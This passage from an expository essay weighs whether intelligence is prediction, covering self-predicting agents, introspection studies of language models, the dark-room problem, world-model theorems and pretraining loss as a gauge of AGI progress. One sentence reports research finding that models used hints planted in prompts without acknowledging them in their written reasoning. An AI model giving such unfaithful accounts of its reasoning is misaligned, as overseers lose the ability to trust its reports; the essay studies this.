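Suppose the agent thinks the other player is probably a copy of itself. It assigns a 40% probability to both cooperating, 40% to both defecting, and 10% to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, it rules out the two outcomes in which it defects, and the chance that the other player cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, the chance that the other player cooperates is only 20%, and its expected reward is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. Self-AIXI would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% either way, so it would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. With these rewards,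 cooperating has the higher expected reward whenever the agent is more than 75% sure that the other player will make the same choice.

The joint hypotheses also affect how well the agent predicts. If both players cooperate, the agent's log loss is 1.32 bits under the joint hypotheses (−log₂ 0.4) and 2 bits under separate ones (−log₂ 0.25). If the players choose differently, the loss is 3.32 bits under the joint hypotheses and still 2 bits under the separate ones. By the agent's own probabilities, the joint hypotheses reduce its loss by 0.28 bits on average. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this average reduction is never negative. But the average depends on the agent's initial probabilities, and an agent that wrongly expects to meet copies of itself would predict worse than one that treats others as unrelated.

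The cooperation depends on the agent's decision theory as well as on self-prediction. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point, and the agent's choice does not cause the other player's. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, would therefore defect even with the same hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They chose it partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they do not show which choice is rational.

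The agent must also never be completely certain of its next action. If it gave defecting a probability of zero, it could not calculate what to expect after defecting, because it would have to divide by zero.

### When agents predict one another

Two agents that predict each other can face a circular problem. If each has a list of strategies the other might be using, the best strategy it works out from that list may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's predictions, and so perhaps its strategy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. To avoid this, the lists have to include from the start the strategies that result from using them.

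Earlier researchers solved this problem for agents like AIXI with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program might query the oracle about whether it is likely to print 1 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time. Meulemans and colleagues extended this method to agents that include themselves in the world, and proved that these agents' predictions of themselves and one another eventually become accurate. No real computer could run these idealized agents.

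A self-model can also simplify planning. AIXI has to work out the best action for every future step, whereas an agent with a self-model can compare its options for the next step and predict what it would do after that. Once it has learned that it has kept improving its choices, it predicts that it will keep improving them.

However, Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead with this method can permanently fail to act as well as its own beliefs allow. As in Leike and Hutter's examples, the failure depends on an unfavorable environment and reference machine. It can happen even when the agent meets the conditions for its predictions to become accurate, so predicting oneself correctly does not guarantee competent action.

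### The self as a model of one's own mind

Agüera y Arcas thinks the self arose from mutual prediction. He starts with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. In the standard test for children, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Younger children tend to choose the box, because they do not yet separate what Sally believes from what is true. They begin to answer correctly between the ages of two and a half and four.

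Animals that live in groups have to predict others who are also predicting them. To anticipate what a companion will do, it helps to know what the companion expects from you, which requires a model of yourself. Agüera y Arcas argues that people form the concept of a self by observing both other people and themselves, much as they form the concept of fruit by seeing many fruits. Antikythera's *Many Worlds* describes planning as the same ability applied to oneself. A traveler who has to catch a bus predicts what he will see, think and do when the time comes, and so cooperates with his future self. On this account, the self is a model that the brain builds and uses, and no single part of the brain contains it.

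Comparisons between species give the theory some support. Among monkeys and apes, those that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex. This fits the idea that social life demands intelligence, but it does not show that modeling others produced the self. Octopuses are harder for the theory to explain because they are clever but mostly solitary. Agüera y Arcas suggests that they need theory of mind to hunt and escape predators, and speculates that their eight partly independent arms may have evolved to model one another. But if the arms of one animal can count as a society, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory.

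### Self-prediction does not require consciousness

A laptop that estimates how long its battery will last predicts its own future state, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Agüera y Arcas treats self-modeling as a skill that experiments can test. He distinguishes it from what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, the feeling of being someone, which need not show in behavior. He still concludes that today's AI models are conscious, because he identifies self-consciousness with the ability to model minds, including one's own. One can reject this conclusion and still accept the predictive definition, which requires only accurate predictions.

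People with blindsight can be very wrong about their own abilities. In 2008 researchers filmed a man who had lost his visual cortex to stroke. He considered himself totally blind, but he walked down a cluttered hospital corridor and avoided every obstacle, because an evolutionarily older visual pathway in his brain still guided his movements. Anyone who relied on his description of himself would have predicted that he would hit the obstacles. A test of self-prediction should therefore compare a system's forecasts of its behavior with what it actually does, and give little weight to how it describes its inner life.

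### Can language models predict themselves?

Researchers usually test whether a language model can predict itself by asking what it would do in a hypothetical situation and then putting it in that situation. Lindsey of Anthropic reviews the early results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs fairly well. But every model did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two rules it would follow when both fitted the situation equally well.

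A model that accurately predicts its own behavior may still not know anything particular about itself. If nearly all models answer a question the same way, a model can predict its own answer by guessing what any model would say. To try to rule this out, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behavior and other models to predict the first model's behavior. The first model did better, and they concluded that it had access to information about itself that its behavior does not reveal.

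*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used a stricter comparison, with twelve models from six developers on nine public benchmarks. A model that learns to imitate another may do badly only because it has seen too few examples, so the study compared a model's claims about itself with what one could infer from the behavior of other models. For example, if a model correctly predicts 80% of its own answers, but the most common answer among the other eleven models would also have been right 80% of the time, the model has shown no knowledge of what distinguishes it from them. The study also asked questions about a generic subject in place of the model itself. It concluded that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and it did not find that more capable models described themselves better.

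These findings may both be correct, because the tasks differ. A model given the hypothetical question can in effect start answering it and report the result, just as a person can find out how she would answer a riddle by answering it. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether a model's description of itself in one context predicts its behavior in another. This is closer to the self-knowledge an agent needs for planning.

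*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes two tests that vary how far ahead a model must predict its own output. In one, the model must name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give, without reasoning step by step, and only an exact match counts. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts the probabilities it would assign to two actions after reasoning at length. The researchers also ask for its immediate judgment. If the prediction repeats that judgment but the probabilities change after reasoning, the model has failed to predict the effect of its reasoning.

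Claims about internal states are harder to check. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Lindsey used a more direct method called concept injection. The experimenter adds the activity pattern that represents a concept to the model's internal activity, then asks whether the model notices anything. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, this can test whether a report depends on the internal state. The test also needs trials with nothing added, since otherwise a model that always claims to notice something would seem to have insight. Lindsey found some ability to notice these additions, and it was greater in more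 capable models. That trend differs from the one in *Strangers to Themselves*, but noticing a change in one's present state is a different skill from describing one's behavior elsewhere.

A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. When researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them. In classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states "mixed".

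Lindsey accepts that a model can model itself better than other models can, but denies that the earlier experiments show it is aware of its own processing. The predictive definition requires neither this awareness nor privileged access. A forecast based on statistics about similar systems counts as much as an equally accurate one based on introspection. The controls are still useful because they show how much a system knows about how it differs from others.

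### What would count as progress

If the definition of intelligence includes self-prediction, a system makes progress when it predicts its own behavior more accurately than a forecaster who knows only how similar systems behave. It must make these predictions before it acts, and they must stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

A benchmark of outside tasks could show no sign of progress in self-prediction. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The first gives itself a 70% chance on every task. The second gives itself 95% on 60 tasks, of which it completes 57, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it completes 13. Both agents score 70% on the benchmark, but the second predicts its own success better, with an average log loss of 0.54 bits per task compared with 0.88 for the first.

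This difference could matter a great deal at work. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, a failed one loses 3, and handing a task to a person scores 0. The first agent would lose an average of 0.2 points per task it attempted, so it should hand over all of them and score 0. The second can attempt the 60 tasks it is confident about, completing 57 and failing 3, and earn 57 − 9 = 48 points. The new employee, who knows from the first day when to ask for help, has some of the same advantage.

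Most benchmarks require an answer to every question and record only whether it is right. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing self-prediction, because players have to learn what their own actions do, but its score does not depend on whether they know their limits. A fuller test would require the system to forecast its own performance and would include other agents that adapt to it. Self-prediction would still mean little by itself, since a system that fails at everything can easily predict that it will fail.

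## Whether prediction is enough without action

Two people look at the same clouds and are equally sure that it will rain. One takes an umbrella. The other leaves hers at home and gets soaked. Chen uses this case against the view that intelligence is simply the ability to predict. The argument rests on three claims that cannot all be true:

1. If intelligence is only accurate prediction, two people who predict equally well are equally intelligent.
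2. These two people predict equally well.
3. The one who took the umbrella is more intelligent.

Chen similarly argues that if accurate prediction is enough for intelligence, a weather model is intelligent. Chen thinks most people would deny that it is.

### Do the two people really predict equally well?

The second claim is doubtful because we do not know why the second person left her umbrella at home. She may not have thought about how wet she would get on the walk from the station. If so, she predicted the rain as well as the first person did but did not predict the consequences of her own choice, so a predictive definition can rank her lower.

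She may also not mind the rain. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and either person loses 2 points from the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. If the first person loses 10 points by getting wet, his expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 7, so he should take it. If the second person loses only 1 point by getting wet, her expected loss is 0.7, so she is right to leave it. They have different tastes, and the third claim is false.

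The umbrella example counts against defining intelligence as prediction only if the woman foresees exactly how wet she will get, minds it a great deal, has the umbrella by the door and still leaves without it. Many people would call her careless rather than unintelligent, and one lapse reveals little about an ability. But someone who constantly failed to act on her predictions, in everything she did, would achieve almost nothing however well she predicted. A definition that rates her as intelligent as the most effective people leaves out part of what most of us mean by intelligence.

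The weather model is a weaker counterexample because it is narrow as well as passive. Many people would call a machine intelligent if it did nothing but answer any question about the future, from crop yields to the results of a drug trial, more accurately than any expert. If they are right, the weather model falls short of intelligence because it is narrow, and the example does not show that intelligence requires action.

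### Choosing as a kind of prediction

Predictive theorists can reply that choosing an action is a matter of prediction. In the account Chen sets out, an agent predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Without those predictions, it would in effect act at random.

Choosing an action requires prediction, but predicting the outcomes does not rank them. Two people can agree on the chance of getting wet with and without an umbrella, but each still needs a preference between wet and dry, and has to act on it. A purely predictive account of intelligence therefore has to explain preferences as predictions too. The free-energy principle does this by treating a goal as something the agent predicts and then makes true. *Predicting green* describes action as choosing whatever will reduce expected future surprise, and applies this even to plants,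 which respond to changing salt levels.

### The dark-room problem

If an agent's only goal is to minimize prediction error, going where nothing happens is easier than learning to predict well. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that an agent can "hack" the minimization of prediction error this way.

The usual answer to the dark-room problem is that surprise depends on the agent's model. An observer who writes down "dark" every hour records a predictable sequence, with an entropy of 0 bits. But if the agent's model gives an hour in the dark a probability of 1/1,024, each of those hours carries 10 bits of surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* uses this distinction to dismiss the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

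This answer works only if the agent keeps expecting light and food despite the evidence against them. After a year in the room, an ordinary forecaster would expect more darkness, and its surprise would fall almost to zero. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, explains goals as predictions with high precision, which means that the brain gives them a lot of weight. Some predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. Any need can give way to another goal, as hunger does in a hunger strike.

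Sun and Firestone dispute this answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. One difficulty is that people also confidently predict things they do not want. A student who is sure she will fail an exam does not set out to fail it. A theory has to explain why predicting a full stomach drives action and predicting failure does not, and the obvious explanation is that she wants to be full and does not want to fail.

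Another answer appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimizes its errors over the long term will explore. They point out that this curiosity follows from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added by hand, and that different versions of the theory make different testable predictions. Suppose an unfamiliar house causes 3 bits of surprise a day. A day of exploring it causes 13 bits but reduces every later day to 1 bit. The 2 bits saved each day make up for the extra 10 in five days. However, my example favors exploring only if the agent has to live in the house. If it could stay forever in a dark room at 0 bits a day, and only total error mattered, it could not do better by leaving.

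Whether an agent that minimizes free energy stays in a dark room therefore depends largely on its preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that free energy has a different minimum for an agent with preferences than for one without. A person's preferences keep her out of the dark room, though a bat's might not. Using "prediction" to mean goals as well as forecasts also makes the theory harder to test. Sims lists doubts about its empirical content among the several concerns called the dark-room problem.

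### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat preferences separately. They call anything that does the work of intelligence intelligent, just as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion is an engine, whatever its parts. They divide that work into prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. They give their reasons in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

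One argument for prediction is that it has a single objective standard. Suppose we pay a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks blue sky is 80% likely, she earns 0.68 on average by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming to be certain. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this reward for exaggeration. It also gives the same total however the questions are divided. If blue sky has a probability of 1/2, and dry ground given a blue sky has a probability of 1/4, the penalties for the two answers are 1 bit and 2 bits. The single answer "blue and dry" has a probability of 1/8 and a penalty of 3 bits.

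Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because predictions can be checked against what happens. Steering has no such shared standard, because people can steer toward any goal. Two equally skilled generals, for example, can fight for opposite ends. The second person in the umbrella case steered badly if she minds getting wet, but if she does not mind, she was steering toward a different goal.

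Prediction and steering also depend on each other. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and change the plan if the magnets prove too weak. Even deciding what to think about next is a form of steering. The imaginary machine that answers every question about the future would therefore need a good deal of skill at steering, at least over its own reasoning. This is a better argument against pure prediction than the example of the weather model, because it applies to broad and powerful predictors.

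Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to combine prediction and steering into one level of intelligence, and their definition does not rank one above the other. They give the stock market as a narrow example of prediction and the chess program Stockfish as one of steering. Measuring steering also requires specifying the goal first, as Legg and Hutter do by making the reward part of the environment.

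### The Extended Predictive Hypothesis

Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Prediction can be spontaneous, as when someone plans a trip, or reactive, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

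Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil for now because he expects the price to fall. The other reserves all the olive presses she can at a low price and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Chen counts her as more intelligent, although they made the same forecast.

Chen also describes a test for a laundry robot. In a simulated world, testers ask the robot when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, which measures prediction. They then check how wet the clothes are, which measures benefit. A person can take the same test with the same information and goal.

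Outside such a test, the benefit is hard to define. An animal that licks its wound behaves intelligently if you believe licking helps the wound heal, but not if you believe it causes infection. Chen accepts this and replies that the everyday concept of intelligence is partly subjective too. That is a weak defense of a definition meant to compare people and machines fairly. The laundry test is fair only because the testers choose the goal in advance. Benefit also depends on resources, since someone who foresaw the same harvest but could not afford to reserve a press would gain nothing.

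The two halves of the definition do not fit together well either. Chen would call someone highly intelligent if they predicted poorly but had many ideas for action, yet the definition requires the benefit to come from accurate prediction. Chen concedes that the definition is less simple than one based on prediction or reward alone, but considers it worth the added complexity.

Chen concludes that today's commercial AI agents are not intelligent, because they only react to inputs or have no benefit of their own to pursue. The first reason is out of date, since the agents that play ARC-AGI-3 explore unfamiliar games, keep track of what they have learned and revise their plans. The second conflicts with how Chen treats people, who count as intelligent when they act for the good of their family or country. It seems that a machine acting for the good of its user should count too.

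### Does competence require prediction?

Defining intelligence as competence leaves open whether a system could succeed at many tasks without predicting anything. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it could, because the world is its own best model and a machine can simply respond to what it senses. By contrast, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published a theorem in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But they proved much less than this suggests, because by their standard a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can count as a model.

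Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a clearer result in *General agents contain world models*. They define an agent as a rule that chooses an action, given a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal is a series of steps, or a choice between several series. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest series.

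Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. One can then estimate every such P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 1/2 and the agent is perfect, so that δ = 0, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that is only half as successful as the best possible one gives an error of at most 0.14 at depth 51. The theorem makes several assumptions:

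- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random.
- The agent meets the standard of success on all goals up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

The proof is a way of questioning the agent. Suppose that pulling a lever releases a coin 30% of the time, and we want to discover this figure by watching the agent:

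1. We give the agent an either-or goal: pull the lever ten times and get at most r coins, or pull it ten times and get more than r. Its first move, left or right, commits it to one or the other.
2. When r is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success, so a good agent chooses that.
3. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches.
4. The switch shows that the median number of coins is 3 out of 10, which puts the probability near 30%. More pulls give a finer estimate.
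5. We repeat this for every state, action and outcome.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less exact.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state, and Richens and colleagues proved that these agents need no world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

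This is good evidence that competence over long series of steps requires knowledge of what actions do. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the either-or goals are questions about probability. To choose well between "at most 3 coins" and "more than 3", an agent has to know which is more likely. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot see the complete state. When the agent cannot see the complete state, the best agent can act randomly after its first move, because only its initial bet matters. Cifuentes also points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations.

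Real agents are also competent in some areas and not in others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect a general agent to know how the world works everywhere, and notes that one badly understood step can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if most tasks never involve it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as fragments spread across prompts, model weights, tools and controlling software. The theorem allows for this, because it shows that an agent's choices contain information about the world but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

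### Does accurate prediction bring understanding?

A predictor can be very accurate without learning the laws behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that repeats the last position.

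The researchers tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it a little further on a related task and examining how it generalized. Scientists likewise use a theory to draw conclusions from small amounts of data. Given 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. In another test, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different nonsensical formulas, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

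Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models almost always predicted legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

The researchers also gave three commercial language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and a few values of the force, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the test was small, the models are old, and the researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces.

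The orbit experiment does not show that the model understood nothing. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions very accurately by treating orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn either kind of model. The original design had divided space into 7,000 bins per coordinate and treated neighboring bins as unrelated, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then looked for physical quantities in the network's internal activity, where an R² of 1 means a perfect match:

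| Past positions available to the model | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model could fit an ellipse and continue the curve when it had 100 positions, but it had to calculate the force when it had only two. The ellipse model predicted distant positions better because noise affected it less, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant rejecting the Newtonian one.

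Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a true world model. They expect the Newtonian model to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. If they are right, a defender of the predictive definition can answer that the test was too narrow. Newton's laws can be used to predict what happens when a rocket fires its engine or a second star passes by, and an ellipse cannot. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on which predictions count, just as the competence definitions depend on which tasks count.

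### How far the two families coincide

Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is, in principle, enough to work out a good plan for any clearly stated goal. The calculation may be too long to do in practice, however. The rules of chess are a perfect world model of the game because they determine exactly which position follows each move, but someone who has just learned them still loses to an experienced player.

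She is also bad at predicting who will win from a given position. A player who could predict that accurately for every position would only have to choose the move with the best predicted result to play superbly. Being able to predict the long-term results of one's own actions, for many different goals, is therefore nearly the same as being competent. But when the predictions concern only the next observation, as in the orbit experiment and in pretraining, a system can predict well without being competent.

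Some new systems make prediction and action harder to separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that predict future observations and actions together, so the same model can simulate the world and decide what to do in it. Such a model still needs a goal from its training or its user. For example, a pretrained language model can predict what either a careful or a careless programmer would write next, and post-training makes it write like the careful one.

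## Prediction error as evidence of progress toward AGI

If intelligence is accurate prediction, a model's loss should indicate how close it is to AGI. Loss is convenient because developers measure it in every pretraining run and don't have to choose a set of tasks. But a forecaster also needs to know what loss would correspond to AGI. One way to estimate this is to calculate how low the loss must be before nobody can tell the model's writing from a person's. Another is to record what models can do at each level of loss and extrapolate.

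### How much text a judge needs

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried the calculation in 2023, in a method they called the Direct Approach. They imagined an ideal judge who knows how probable each token would be if a person were writing, and how probable if the model were. She has to work out which of them wrote a text:

1. She begins with even odds.
2. For each token, she divides the probability that a person would write it by the probability that the model would, and multiplies the odds by the result. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the odds on a human author rise by a factor of 1.2.
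3. She stops when the odds reach 100 to 1 either way.

If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the model's excess loss per token. This is the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, which is above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. Therefore:

tokens needed ≈ ln(100) / excess loss per token

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page of text. If the excess is 0.001, she needs about 4,600 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper.

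Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if a model could write whole papers that an ideal judge could not distinguish from scientists' papers, it could probably do the scientists' work. They treated the computation needed for this as an upper limit on what AI would need to transform the economy, because it might do so long before it could imitate people so well. They also allowed for human judges needing more text than an ideal judge to tell the difference.

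To estimate the computation, they used a formula that DeepMind had published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the estimated floor. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives an excess loss of 0.25. With that excess, the judge would identify human text after about 19 tokens. By this formula, reducing the excess to 0.01 would take about a billion times as much computation.

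That figure depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from the charts in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. Their fit was better, and it gave a floor of 1.82 and different values for the other constants. With these values, Chinchilla's excess is 0.16, and reaching 0.01 would take about 5 million times as much computation, which is about 1/200 of the earlier estimate.

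Loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, but the model's usefulness depends on what it writes itself. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of producing a nonsense token that no person would write. It gives every human token 99% of the correct probability, so its excess loss is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. The judge would still need about 460 tokens to recognize a human text. But if the model wrote the text, the first nonsense token would appear after about 100 tokens on average and immediately show that the text wasn't human. In a task of 10,000 tokens, the model would make about 100 of these mistakes. Another model that only slightly misjudged how often people use certain synonyms could have the same excess loss and do the task well.

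### People are worse at predicting tokens

Human-level next-token prediction does not seem to be enough for AGI, since language models that fall short of AGI already exceed it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with language models in two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token of a text. In the other, they saw the true token beside an alternative and said how likely each was, which gave an estimate of human perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse than even Ada, a small version of GPT-3.

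Ada was a weak model by any practical standard. If AGI meant matching people at predicting the next token, it would have arrived before ChatGPT. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a different threshold for AGI.

A defender of the predictive definition can answer that people rarely need to predict exact words. The next token may depend on formatting, or on which of two synonyms an author prefers. Predicting what someone means, or what will happen if you turn the steering wheel, matters more in daily life. This defense is reasonable, but it implies that loss on text does not measure the ability the defender has in mind. The Direct Approach avoids this problem because it uses human writing as its standard, and people can write without being able to state the probability of each word.

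### Lower loss and higher test scores

There is better evidence that loss tracks useful abilities. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how well about 30 openly available pretrained models from many developers compressed recent web pages, code and scientific papers. They compared each model's compression with its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently.

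The better a model compressed text, the higher it scored on average. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score, so a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. This is strong evidence because the models differed in size, design and training data.

However, Huang and colleagues tested models before post-training, so their study could not show what happens when developers greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its loss. Reasoning models soon provided a test of this.

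### The losses that OpenAI published

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the strongest recent case for loss as an indicator in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He argues that most AI methods are ways of using an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He therefore regards progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes loss as a measure that developers could share.

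He also published the losses of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own software, which the models had not seen in training. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, from which reasoning models developed |
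| Current models | below 0.80 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further abilities that will change the field to appear when the loss is between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what these abilities will be, and says that perhaps nobody tests for them today. He thinks AI research could see a similar run of results as early as 2027.

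The numerical differences are small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the model at 0.76 as if it were choosing among 2.1. Much of any program is easy to predict, so a large change on the few difficult tokens can change the average only slightly.

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any benchmark, whereas OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years. Developers also keep learning to get more from the same amount of computation. Loss reflects the gains that come from better pretraining, which a count of training operations would miss. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

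The losses did not fall at a steady rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation that pretraining still produces gains, and noted that closed labs rarely release such information.

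At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. Even someone who accepts Pachocki's rule therefore has to judge whether the recent rate will last.

### How a capability index works

Critics of Pachocki's proposal compared loss with a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the best-known one, which drew on nearly 40 benchmarks when it began. Models are evaluated on different benchmarks of varying difficulty, so a plain average would not work. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model ranks higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated more difficult when capable models do badly on it.

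The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who answered different questions. Its basic formula is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Suppose a is 0.1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140. Model A scores 88% on it, which puts its capability at 160. Model A scores 27% on a new, harder benchmark, so the new benchmark must have a difficulty of 170. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scores 50%, which puts its capability at 170. The index can now compare B with models that took only the old benchmark, even if B would get nearly full marks on it. In practice, a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

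The size of a point depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as with degrees of temperature. In this example, a 10-point increase multiplies the odds of success on a task by 2.7. No value of the index corresponds to AGI, so a forecaster who uses it still has to choose a threshold.

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

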